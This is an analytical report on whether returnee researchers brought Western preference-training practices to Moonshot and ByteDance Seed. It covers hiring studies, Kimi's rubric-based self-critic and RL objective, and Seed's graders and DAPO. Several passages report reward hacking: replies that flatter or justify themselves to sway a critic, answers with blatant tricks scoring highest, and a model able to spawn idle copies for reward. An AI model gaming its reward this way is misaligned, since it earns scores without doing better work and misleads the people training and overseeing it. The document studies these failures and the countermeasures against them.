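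Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, applied this method to patents. They found that firms were already citing an inventor's patents more than comparable ones before they hired the inventor, presumably because they hired people whose work already interested them. This weakens the simpler comparison that Song and colleagues had used, since part of the apparent effect of hiring existed beforehand.

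After subtracting that earlier interest, they still found that the hiring firm's use of the recruit's old inventions rose by about 202%. But almost half of the rise came from the recruit building on her own ideas, and only a third came from colleagues who had not worked with her. Her share also stayed surprisingly high over time. If that holds for AI, a practice that a researcher brings from Google may stay with that researcher and a few close collaborators, and the lab may lose much of it when the researcher leaves.

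Another problem is that firms hire when they are about to change anyway. ByteDance may have recruited Wu because it had already decided to spend more on its models. *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards* (Giannetti, Liao and Yu, 2014) addresses this problem for Chinese companies by using differences in when provinces introduced tax breaks, housing and other incentives to attract highly skilled emigrants back. Guangdong did so in 1999 and Beijing in 2000, but Shanghai waited until 2005, four years after the much poorer Yunnan and Inner Mongolia. Most directors live in the province where their company has its headquarters, so each policy gave local firms more potential directors with foreign experience, for reasons that had little to do with any one firm's plans.

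The researchers read the biographies of 32,823 directors at 1,667 listed companies between 1999 and 2009. Companies that gained directors with foreign experience because of the policies became more valuable and more productive, and their profits rose in later years. They also exported more and manipulated their reported earnings less.

This study is the closest of these to the present question because it concerns Chinese organisations and the people at the top of them. Its main weakness also applies to Yang and Wu. The provinces wanted exceptional people, and Giannetti and colleagues concede that they can't cleanly separate talent from foreign experience. They do have suggestive evidence that the experience mattered. Companies expanded in the same countries where their directors had studied or worked. Directors who had been in countries with strong management practices, such as Germany or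 Sweden, were associated with gains in efficiency, while those who had been in countries with strong corporate governance were associated with closer links between chief executives' pay and results. The changes therefore matched the type of experience, as the specificity test requires.

The study did not count work at a foreign company's Chinese branch as foreign experience. Under that rule, Jiang Daxin's sixteen years at Microsoft in Beijing would not count, though his American doctorate would.

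Nobody has a comparable natural experiment for AI labs. China has only a handful of large ones, and they borrow from one another, as Moonshot did from DeepSeek. If a returnee introduces a practice at one lab and competitors adopt it within months of its publication, comparing labs with and without returnees will show no difference, even though a returnee started the practice.

### Why alignment practice may travel differently

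The patent studies deal with knowledge that firms guarded. When Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused to license it their technology. Micron, then a start-up short of money, sold it designs but was reluctant to reveal the know-how behind them. Song and colleagues recount that Samsung therefore hired Korean engineers away from American companies, and opened a lab in Silicon Valley partly for those who did not want to move back to Korea. It mastered its first memory chip, the 64K DRAM, in six months, though rivals had predicted it would need more than three years. In 1989, 28 of its 36 development team leaders had studied or worked abroad.

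A lab that wanted to use RLHF in 2023 was in a much easier position because Ouyang and colleagues had already published the method in detail. But papers tend to leave out the experience of doing it, such as which experiments failed or how to notice early that a model is gaming its reward. Returnees may therefore affect how quickly and how well a lab does preference training more than whether it does so.

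In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied when engineers who moved from American firms to firms in other countries transferred knowledge to their new employers. Transfer was more likely when the new employer was less tied to its existing methods, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance to work on its core models, where its Seed team already had two years of experience. By these criteria, a less famous hire who set up safety testing at a lab that had none would be more likely to have brought a practice with them.

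Safety work is as much an organisational choice as a skill. An engineer may know how to red-team a model, but someone else decides whether to delay a release because of what the red team found. The closest parallel is Wang's *Activating Cross-border Brokerage* (2015), which concerns workplace practices rather than patents. It covers 4,183 people from 81 countries who had worked in the United States on exchange visas and gone home. One of them, Jorge, returned to a building-materials company in Mexico and tried to raise its safety standards. The company had never held formal safety meetings, and his main difficulty was convincing his bosses and colleagues that he was right. According to Columbia Business School, much of the business knowledge that such visitors acquire never reaches their home countries.

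Wang found that returnees were better at passing on practices when they had been closely involved in their workplace abroad and were closely involved in the one at home, and that each kind of involvement increased the benefit of the other. Yang has worked in China since 2019, but his experience inside American companies consists of internships. Wu spent seventeen years at Google but, if the profiles that place him in California are right, has a weaker connection with colleagues in Beijing. Wang also found that ties abroad gave returnees less of an advantage in workplaces that already had other returnees, which applies to ByteDance more than to most employers.

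Patents are also easier to trace than alignment work because the law obliges inventors to disclose what they built on, and an examiner checks the list. AI labs choose what to put in their technical reports, so a lab may use a safety practice that its report omits, or describe at length one that played only a small part in the finished model.

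## Does Moonshot's preference training follow Western designs?

Moonshot's preference training follows a Western design in outline. Its Kimi models go from supervised examples to reinforcement learning, the order OpenAI set out for InstructGPT. Some parts of the process are Moonshot's own, some come from other Chinese labs, and where Moonshot credits American work, it cites public papers. Yang and his co-founders Zhou Xinyu, Zhang Yutao and Wu Yuxin did not write any of those papers. The closest personal link is Yang's mentor during a summer at Facebook in 2017, who later worked on models that grade their own answers.

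### Supervised training and checkable tasks

OpenAI first fine-tuned InstructGPT on answers written by contractors. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot instead used mostly answers from its other models, after models or human judges had filtered out the weak answers. According to *Kimi K2*, human annotators also contributed. OpenAI gave the number of its contractors and their instructions, but Moonshot gives neither for its annotators, so there is little to compare on this point.

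Much of the new material taught the model to use tools, which are outside programs, such as a database or a calendar, that a model can call. Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more. It then generated thousands of simulated assistants, each with its own tools and tasks, and gave every task a rubric defining success. One model played the user, and a simulator stood in for the tools and returned realistic results, including partial failures. Before any reinforcement learning started, another model compared each finished run with its rubric, and Moonshot kept as training examples only the runs that met it.

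During reinforcement learning, Moonshot uses automatic checks wherever it can, including outside mathematics and code. A program checks instructions such as "answer in under 100 words", and a model judges those that need interpretation. Moonshot found it needed a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For faithfulness to sources, it trained a judge model that goes through an answer sentence by sentence and flags factual claims the supplied text doesn't support. Moonshot also trains on automatically generated attack prompts in this phase.

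### How Kimi K2 judges its own answers

None of these checks can measure the quality of a poem or a piece of advice. To judge responses to such requests, OpenAI used a separate reward model, while Moonshot uses K2 itself.

K2 writes several answers to a prompt and then, as critic, compares them in pairs using a combination of rubrics. Core rubrics describe how the assistant should behave in general, prescriptive rubrics forbid particular tricks for winning a comparison, and Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot can make a rubric mandatory. K2 may weigh the others against what it has already learned about good answers, so a different model with the same rubrics could rank the answers differently.

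Moonshot first trained K2 as a critic during the supervised stage, using a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets. Moonshot doesn't name these datasets in its report, but the best-known open-source ones include the human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. If Moonshot used those, the judgements of Anthropic's crowdworkers helped to shape the critic, even though nobody at Moonshot had worked at Anthropic. The in-house datasets may have reflected different preferences.

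Because K2 acts as the critic of its own answers, training will strengthen any bad habit that the critic favors. To counter this, Moonshot retrains the critic on tasks with checkable answers throughout reinforcement learning, so that it improves along with the model whose answers it ranks. For example, if K2 writes four solutions to a mathematics problem and a program finds that two are correct, Moonshot can check whether the critic preferred those two and train it to judge better.

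This assumes that skill in judging mathematics carries over to judging something like a letter of condolence. Some of it probably does, such as noticing that an answer contradicts itself, but checking mathematics seems less likely to teach a critic which letter is kinder. Moonshot credits the whole framework with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but it doesn't compare K2 with versions trained without the critic or with a critic that wasn't retrained.

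K2's overall results are consistent with the claim, though they don't separate the effect of preference training from that of everything else in K2. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a model, K2 won 85.0% of comparisons, against 68.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2 won 54.5% and Opus 59.7%.

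### What the rubrics reward

In an appendix, Moonshot lists its three core rubrics, which it describes as the "fundamental values" of its assistant. They mostly concern the assistant's manner.

"Clarity and Relevance" favours short answers that address what the user wanted. If the user needs a choice made, the response should give "a single, well-defined answer". "Conversational Fluency and Engagement" rewards dialogue that flows naturally, suits the occasion in tone, and uses follow-up questions sparingly. "Objective and Grounded Interaction" calls for responses that stick to the substance of a request, and penalises remarks about how odd the question is and "unwarranted flattery or excessive praise".

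The core rubrics have nothing on harm to other people, privacy, fairness, the law or when to refuse. They don't cover accuracy either, although Moonshot lists factuality and safety among the framework's aims. Other parts of the training may be meant to handle factuality and safety, since the faithfulness judge deals with unsupported claims and the attack prompts deal with safety. The data team's rubrics may also cover them, but the appendix doesn't include those rubrics. The core rubrics also have no rules on Chinese political content.

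The principles in Anthropic's constitution dealt with harmfulness. Moonshot uses a similar procedure, but mainly to teach the qualities that Anthropic left to human judges.

The two prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a reply scores well without being a better answer. "Initial Praise" bars replies from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and "Explicit Justification" bars sentences explaining why the reply is good. Such compliments and justifications are ways to sway the critic. For example, a reply that ends by saying it has covered every part of the request may persuade the critic that it has.

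Moonshot acknowledges that these rules may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because the framework penalises hedges such as "I might be wrong" and rewards decisive recommendations. Moonshot attributes the ban on hedging to its prescriptive rules, but neither of the two it printed bans hedging, so the published list is probably incomplete. Someone who asks K2 which of two medicines is better for them could get one confident name when a careful doctor would ask more questions. Bai and colleagues had struggled with the opposite fault, evasiveness.

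Moonshot's preferences about response style seem like decisions about a consumer product. Any chatbot company, wherever its founders had studied, could have learned from its own users that people like brief, direct answers and get tired of compliments.

### The reinforcement-learning objective

Both kinds of judgement, from programs and from the critic, feed into the same calculation. For each prompt $x$, the previous version of the model writes $K$ answers, $y_1$ to $y_K$. Each answer gets a reward $r(x, y_i)$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the group. Training then adjusts the new version of the model to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over prompts:

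$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the new and previous versions give to an answer, and $\tau$ is a positive constant that Moonshot sets.

A square is smallest when the thing inside it is zero. For each answer, that happens when

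$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} = e^{(r-\bar r)/\tau}$$

Suppose K2 writes four answers to a mathematics problem and two are right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. With $\tau = 1$, the target is to multiply the probability of each right answer by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, and that of each wrong answer by $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61.

The same four answers give different targets if more or fewer of them are right:

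| Rewards | Average | Multiply right answers by | Multiply wrong answers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2.12 | 0.78 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.47 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

A rare success changes the model more than a common one does. If the model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the reward doesn't change the model, so Moonshot selects problems of moderate difficulty. It measures difficulty by how often the model gets each problem right after supervised training.

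The model can't always reach these targets. If the four answers were the only possible ones and each started at 25%, multiplying the two right answers by 1.65 and the two wrong ones by 0.61 would give probabilities that add up to 113%. The closest the model could get is about 36% for each right answer and 14% for each wrong one.

The constant $\tau$ controls the size of each step. With $\tau = 10$, the multipliers for rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 move closer to 1, to 1.05 for the right answers and 0.95 for the wrong ones. The square also penalises raising or lowering a probability too much. With $\tau = 1$, each answer in the example contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the total at the start of the update, when the probabilities haven't changed. If the model then tripled the probability of a right answer, that answer would contribute $(0.5 - \ln 3)^2$, about 0.36, which is worse than leaving its probability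 unchanged.

For open-ended prompts, the reward has to come from the critic's ranking, but Moonshot doesn't give the formula. If the reward were the share of comparisons each answer wins, four answers ranked without ties would get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With $\tau = 1$, the targets would be 1.65, 1.18, 0.85 and 0.61, so the second-best answer would become slightly more likely and the third slightly less.

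OpenAI's penalty in InstructGPT measured drift from the fixed supervised version throughout training, while Moonshot compares each version with the one just before, so small changes can add up to a large one. If an answer started out very rare and met a target of becoming 1.65 times as likely in each of ten successive rounds, it would end up about 148 times as likely as at the start.

Moonshot adds three things to this calculation for K2. It sets a maximum answer length for each type of task, and cuts off and penalises answers that exceed it, because longer answers take more computation and often aren't worth it outside hard reasoning problems. It starts training with a lot of randomness in the answers, so that the model tries unusual approaches, and reduces the randomness later. It also trains the model on hand-picked, high-quality examples at the same time, so that K2 doesn't forget useful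 things while concentrating on its reinforcement-learning tasks. These examples probably also provide some of the anchoring that OpenAI got from its fixed reference point.

### Where the parts came from

The table lists the main parts of K2's post-training, the earlier work that Moonshot credits for each, and where that work came from.

| Part of the training | Earlier work Moonshot cites | Origin | Was a Moonshot founder on that team? |
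|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning objective | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot, January 2025 | In-house |
| Extra training on curated examples | The InstructGPT paper | OpenAI, 2022 | No |
| Faithfulness judge | FACTS Grounding | Google, January 2025 | No |
| Generated instructions | AutoIF | Alibaba's Qwen team, 2024 | No |
| Simulated tool use | ACEBench | Huawei and Chinese university researchers, 2025 | No |
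| Common interface for training tasks | OpenAI Gym | OpenAI, 2016 | No |
| Model ranks its own answers against rubrics | None | Resembles work at Anthropic (2022) and Meta (2024) | No, though Yang interned with one of the Meta authors in 2017 |

The extra training on curated examples has the clearest American origin, including its name. OpenAI used the label "ptx", from "pretraining text", for the InstructGPT variant that mixed ordinary text prediction back into training. Moonshot calls its version a "PTX loss" and cites Ouyang and colleagues, but it mixes in hand-selected examples instead of bulk pretraining text, so the label no longer quite fits. The leftover name helps trace the practice to the InstructGPT paper, which anyone could download in 2022. Of the returnees discussed earlier, only Xu Jiang, who now makes robots, helped write that paper.

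The faithfulness judge also has a documented source, Google's FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answer stays within a long document that the user supplies. Moonshot turned the idea behind the test into a training signal. K2 then scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, above the 86.6 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That result is less surprising because Moonshot trained K2 with a judge inspired by the test, though K2 also did well on two other tests of unsupported claims. Yang's American research ended more than five years before Google published FACTS Grounding, so he could not have learned of it during that research.

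The self-judging critic is harder to trace because Moonshot cites nothing for it. The report's 92 references omit two clear precedents, Constitutional AI and Meta's January 2024 work on self-rewarding language models. In Meta's work, a model scored its own answers out of five, and Meta trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, repeating the cycle several times.

Yang's mentor at Facebook, Jason Weston, was one of the Meta authors. No other Moonshot founder had worked directly with someone who helped devise a method K2 resembles. This is weak evidence of influence, because the internship ended more than six years before the paper appeared, and Mechanical Turker Descent, Yang's project from around that time, did not involve a model grading itself. Yang may have followed Weston's papers more closely than most readers, but so did many people who had never met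 Weston. The designs also differ, since Moonshot's critic compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and Moonshot keeps correcting it using tasks whose results can be checked.

By 2025, American and Chinese labs routinely used models to judge answers. Under the specificity test, Moonshot's use of the practice is therefore almost no evidence of who brought it there. The missing citations could mean that the team considered the idea common knowledge, or that it developed the design from its own earlier work.

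The Chinese sources are as prominent as the American ones. Moonshot modelled part of its instruction data on a method from Alibaba, a direct competitor, and its tool-use data on an English and Chinese benchmark that Huawei researchers helped to create. This suggests that Moonshot's founders did not rely mainly on what they had learned in the United States.

Yao Shunyu, an American-trained Chinese researcher, influenced Moonshot through a publication while working for someone else. He is the first author of τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools while dealing with a simulated customer. Moonshot cites τ-bench as a reason to evaluate tool use thoroughly, and reports K2's results on the test's successor. Yao is now at Tencent and has no known connection with Moonshot.

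All this concerns the founders. Some of the K2 report's other contributors may have worked on preference training at an American lab. The report lists well over a hundred names alphabetically, without roles or former employers, so readers can't tell whether one of those people wrote the rubrics or designed the critic.

### From k1.5 to K2.5

The k1.5 model gave Moonshot the reinforcement-learning objective that it later used for K2, along with the idea of limiting answer length by problem. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on the model Moonshot released the following winter, changes the objective. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) separately instead of the whole answer:

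$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\left[\text{Clip}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}},\alpha,\beta\right)\left(r_j-\bar r\right) - \tau\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right)^2\right]$$

The sums run over every token $i$ of every answer $j$, $N$ is the total number of tokens, and each probability is now for a single token. Moonshot writes that it minimises this expression, but the printed version only makes sense if it is maximised, so a minus sign seems to be missing.

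The function "Clip" stops the reward from pushing a token whose probability has already changed too much. For example, if the limits allow a probability to halve or double, the reward stops affecting a token in a good answer once it has become more than twice as likely. Moonshot introduced this limit because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities, and the errors can build up until training becomes unstable. Moonshot found the change essential for long tasks with many tool calls.

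Moonshot explains the change by comparing it with PPO, the OpenAI algorithm behind InstructGPT's reinforcement stage. PPO also limits large changes, but it still lets the reward correct a token that has moved the wrong way. If a token in a good answer has become three times less likely, PPO will push it back up. Under Moonshot's rule, the reward has no effect on that token, and only the squared penalty pulls it back. Moonshot is adapting an American method here, but it is a standard one that any well-read engineer would know.

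In K2.5's supervised stage, Moonshot again uses its own models, K2 and a reasoning version called K2 Thinking, to write many of the candidate answers, though human annotators still take part. Moonshot found that adding image examples designed by people made the model generalise worse than supervised training on text alone, possibly because there was too little good visual data.

K2 used rubrics to score open-ended replies, and K2.5 extends the approach with what Moonshot calls generative reward models. These grade chat as well as coding agents, search agents and agents that produce things like documents or web pages. They supplement the automatic checks. For example, a reward model can mark down a web page that passes every test but is ugly. The qualities Moonshot gives as examples of what they look for are helpfulness, readiness to respond, relevance, the right amount of detail, attractive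 output and strict obedience to instructions. Safety is again not among the examples.

To make the reward models harder to exploit, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task instead of one set of values for everything. A trick that earns a high score under one rubric may then fail under another.

Moonshot disclosed that it used open-source and in-house preference datasets to prepare K2 to act as a judge. Its account of K2.5's post-training doesn't mention such datasets. They may still be in use, since K2.5 builds on K2, but Moonshot now describes written criteria and models that apply them instead of collections of human choices.

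K2.5 also shows how far Moonshot's rewards have moved from human preferences between answers. Part of its training teaches the model to direct a "swarm" of copies that work in parallel. Moonshot rewards it for the quality of the final result and, early in training, for creating copies at all, because it otherwise tends to do everything itself. The model could exploit that second reward by creating many copies with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot also rewards it for subtasks that the copies finish. Both extra rewards are phased out as training proceeds.

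Brevity is a value in the core rubrics, but it also saves computing time, and a company short of chips has reason to want that regardless of Western influence. Models trained under K2's length limits kept giving short answers even when a hard problem justified a long one, so for K2.5 Moonshot alternates between training periods with and without a limit. The limit applies only to problems the model already solves often enough, and Moonshot sets it from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. In a test on K2 Thinking, this shortened outputs by 25–30% on average with little loss of accuracy.

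### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes post-training as reinforcement learning in three domains (general, agentic and coding) at several levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it answers. According to Kimi (2026), K3 used maximum effort by default at launch, and low- and high-effort modes were to follow.

*Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, describes supervised training, followed by the training of nine expert models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and then distillation from all nine into one model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the same release, adds that Moonshot built all nine teachers itself, which distinguishes this distillation from the alleged training on Claude's outputs.

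Diogenes describes the last step as on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answers and learns from the probability the teacher assigns to each token. Training therefore covers mistakes the student tends to make, which might never appear in answers written by the teacher.

The abstract mentions neither rubrics nor preference data, but it is only one paragraph long, so the omission is no sign that Moonshot abandoned either. Automatic checks work well for the coding domain and much of the agentic domain. The general domain presumably includes the poems, advice and conversation that K2's rubrics were meant to judge. If Moonshot still scores those against rubrics, the rubrics now shape the three general teachers, and the released model learns Kimi's manners indirectly, from those teachers.

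## Did ByteDance Seed's training methods change after it hired from Google?

ByteDance Seed's published training methods changed soon after Wu Yonghui arrived from Google in February 2025, but most of the changes have a documented source in DeepSeek's work or in projects that Seed's staff had probably started before he came. Wu's case is a better test than Yang's because Seed had been training models for about two years when he joined, so its methods before and after his arrival can be compared.

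### Post-training before Wu

Seed's last major Doubao release before Wu arrived was Doubao-1.5-pro, in January 2025. According to the change log of verl, Seed's reinforcement learning software, a preview version of the model trained for reasoning scored 70.0 out of 100 on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest that developers often use to test models. Seed was therefore already doing large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics. The software dates from 2024, when ByteDance engineers and researchers at the University of Hong Kong published its design.

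*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of Seed's preference training around this time. The paper came out on 3 April 2025, 45 days after Wu's reported start date, and he is not one of its eight authors. Some of the work probably predates his start. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), Seed's report on a reasoning model it announced a week later, cites the paper in describing how Seed used records from Doubao-1.5-pro's reinforcement learning to discard easy prompts.

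Seed first trained the model on answers that people had written, as OpenAI had done, and then built three kinds of grader:

- An ordinary reward model of the InstructGPT type, known in the field as a Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score of its own.
- A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers together and produces a score between 0 and 1 for how they compare.
- Verifiers check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code.

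The generative reward model compared each new answer with a reference answer. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For everything else, it was the best of several answers from the supervised model, as chosen by the Bradley-Terry model. Seed then used OpenAI's PPO algorithm to train the model on the scores from the generative reward model and the verifiers.

Shen and colleagues added five million new prompts to the original million and got no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then fell. About 90% of the new prompts had scored above 0.5, meaning the grader rated the model's answers above the references. The researchers read the answers and found that many were worse, and that those with the most blatant tricks scored highest. They then kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores and began training on code and mathematics,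 where cheating is harder. This raised the score on one of their test sets by 1.1 points.

Seed took both of its newer graders from elsewhere. Shen and colleagues credit the verifiers to DeepSeek-R1 and the generative reward model to a paper by Zhang and others, and add that DeepSeek-V3 had already adopted that kind of reward model. Zhang's paper appears to be *Generative Verifiers* (2024), several of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind. If so, an idea from Google did reach Seed's preference training, but the paper was public, and Wu isn't listed as an author of the Seed paper that credits it.

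### DAPO

*DAPO* (2025) appeared on 17 March 2025, four weeks after Wu's reported start. It covers reinforcement learning on mathematics, without human preferences. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The researchers avoided a learned reward model because such models are prone to reward hacking. They also had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check without mistakes. For instance, a problem whose answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$ now asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

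The starting point was GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek published in 2024. The model answers each problem several times, and each answer gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training pushes that answer up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward for that problem and $s$ is the standard deviation. DAPO uses 16 answers per problem. If 4 are right and 12 are wrong, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

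As with Kimi K2, the model learns nothing from problems it always gets right or always gets wrong. Moonshot filtered its problems by difficulty before training, whereas DAPO discards such problems during training and draws others until the batch is full.

DAPO makes three other changes to GRPO:

- **More room for unlikely words.** The usual limit lets a token's probability rise by at most 20% for each batch of answers. A token at 1% can then reach only 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%, which makes it easier for the model to try something unusual.
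- **Equal weight for every token.** GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a long answer counts for less. DAPO averages over all tokens together, and a long answer full of gibberish gets its full share of the penalty.
- **A gradual penalty for length.** Training cuts off answers that run too long, and a fixed penalty for these would punish sound reasoning for its length alone. In DAPO the penalty grows with the excess.

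With all of these in place, the score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 30 to 50, while DeepSeek's own experiment on the same base model scored 47. Discarding uninformative problems gave the largest single gain, 8 points. These numbers are uncertain, because *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that two runs of this kind of training can differ by as much as 10 points, especially when the model has had no supervised training, and DAPO's had none. The total gain of 20 points is too large for that variation to explain, but the 3-point lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance.

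Almost nothing in DAPO suggests Google's influence. The algorithm came from DeepSeek, the base model from Alibaba's Qwen team and the software from Seed. The stated aim was to work out what DeepSeek and OpenAI had left out of their reports. The project lead, Yu Qiying, was affiliated with both Tsinghua University and Seed. Wu is one of eight people listed under "Supervision".

### How Seed turns a preference into a reward

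On 8 April, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) published *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, with Wu as the last of six authors. Of Seed's papers from that spring, it comes closest to alignment in the Western sense, because it is about how to learn what people prefer.

Their complaint about ordinary RLHF follows from the formula in InstructGPT, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Human comparisons determine how far apart the scores for two answers to the same prompt should be, but they don't put poems and summaries on the same scale. Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly, so if the reward model happens to spread its scores for poems more widely, training will push harder on poems for no good reason.

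Xu and colleagues instead ask a language model a question in words: given this prompt, is answer A better than answer B, yes or no? Answer B is a fixed reference, and the probability of "yes" becomes the reward. Language models tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the method asks the question in both orders and averages:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{yes, the new answer is better}) + P(\text{no, the reference is not better})\right]$$

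Suppose the model gives 80% to "yes" when the new answer comes first, and 60% to "no" when the reference does. The reward is the average, 0.7. If the two answers are identical, the two questions are also identical. A model that gives 70% to "yes" then gives 30% to "no", so the reward is 0.5, as it should be for a tie.

The reward can never exceed 1, which discourages reward hacking. On the old scoring scale, going from 1 point ahead of the reference to 3 adds 0.22 to the reward, while going from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05. A model that is already beating the reference gains little by adding more of whatever the grader scores highly.

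Seed trained the grader on human labellers' preferences, using 261,760 comparisons. It can also add a written rule to the question, but does so only for prompts that need one. Moonshot relies much more on written rules, since K2 judges its own answers against rubrics. Finding out what values Doubao learned would therefore require the labellers' instructions, which the paper does not print. Xu and colleagues report better results than ordinary RLHF on internal and public tests. The internal tests cover seven abilities, such as coding, instruction following and knowledge, but not safety.

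*Seed1.5-Thinking*, published on 10 April, combines these methods. For tasks such as creative writing, translation and role-play, Seed adopted the pairwise grader from Xu and colleagues. For tasks with a right answer it used verifiers, replacing a plain language model with one that reasons before it decides. On 456 human-labelled cases that the plain verifier could not handle reliably, it judged 82.7% correctly and the reasoning verifier 99.3%. For example, the plain verifier only sometimes accepted $2^{19}$ as equal to 524,288.

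The two kinds of reward are easier to combine when both run from 0 to 1. An ordinary reward model can occasionally produce an extreme score, which would outweigh a verifier's yes or no, and Seed found that training was more stable with the pairwise grader. *ByteDance's Latest Thinking Model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5 Technical Details Disclosed* presents this "dual-track" system as the team's innovation. Writing a week before the technical report, Shen and colleagues had combined the same two kinds of grader and credited both to others.

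Most of the training data that bears on values predated Wu's tenure. Seed had changed how it converted human preferences into a reward, but it trained the reward model on the same human comparisons it had used for Doubao-1.5-pro, mostly on creative writing and summarisation. The open-ended prompts also came from that model's training, as did about 100,000 of the 400,000 supervised examples, including the ones on safety.

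Google has published little about how it combines different kinds of reward in training Gemini. Its mid-2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions using checkable rewards together with generative rewards from models, but doesn't explain the method, and it came out after Seed's April papers. Seed's approach does loosely resemble Google's, but DeepSeek had already published both kinds of reward, so the resemblance would exist whether or not Seed had hired anyone from Google. Shen and colleagues also group Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude as systems that still use PPO-style reinforcement learning, which makes Seed's choice of PPO ordinary.

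### From Seed 1.8 to Seed 2.0

Seed kept the pairwise method and extended it to images. *RewardDance* (September 2025) applies it to ByteDance's image generator, Seedream 3.0. The test score was 80.7 with a conventional grader, which outputs only a number; 81.0 with a generative grader that looked at one image at a time; and 81.6 with one that compared two. These gains are small. The researchers also found that larger graders were harder to exploit.

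Author lists for the main language models reveal little about who did what. Wu's name is in the long contributor list of the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), and the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) opens with hundreds of names in alphabetical order. According to TechNode's *ByteDance releases Doubao Seed 2.0* (2026), ByteDance released Seed 2.0 in February 2026 and compared its Pro version with GPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison shows which products ByteDance wanted to match, but Seed could have aimed at Gemini's scores while training with entirely different rewards.

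### What could Wu have changed in eight weeks?

The spring papers came out too soon after Wu's arrival for him to have started most of the work in them.

| Paper | Published | Days after Wu's reported start | Wu's place in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 17 March 2025 | 28 | One of eight supervisors |
| Shen and colleagues | 3 April 2025 | 45 | None |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 April 2025 | 50 | Last of six authors |
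| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | 10 April 2025 | 52 | In the alphabetical list of contributors |

A team that already had the software could perhaps run DAPO's experiments in four weeks, but it is much less likely to have done so under a head who had just joined. Eight weeks is implausible for *Seed1.5-Thinking*, which had well over 200 contributors and a 200-billion-parameter model to train. Wu may have shaped how Seed finished and presented the work, or pressed for publication. In many research groups the last author is the senior person who oversees the project, and sometimes the one whose idea it was, but being listed last doesn't show which.

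Yan Lin and Yue Yu co-wrote all four papers, as well as a March 2025 paper on PPO that supplied some of the techniques in *Seed1.5-Thinking*. Wu is not an author of the PPO paper, and he is not among the 16 "core contributors" to *Seed1.5-Thinking*, who include both Yan and Yue. If a few people were responsible for Seed's approach to rewards, Yan and Yue are better candidates than Wu.

DeepSeek-R1 is the other obvious explanation. It came out in January 2025, about a month before Wu started, and showed that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards could produce a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek's app also overtook ByteDance's Doubao in daily users in late January, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, admitted to staff that the company had fallen short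 in AI, and Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* notes that the reorganisation followed a week later. DeepSeek's success could have led to both the reorganisation around Wu and the new training methods, without either causing the other. Hiring a Google vice president usually takes longer than a month, though, so ByteDance may have been recruiting him before R1 appeared.

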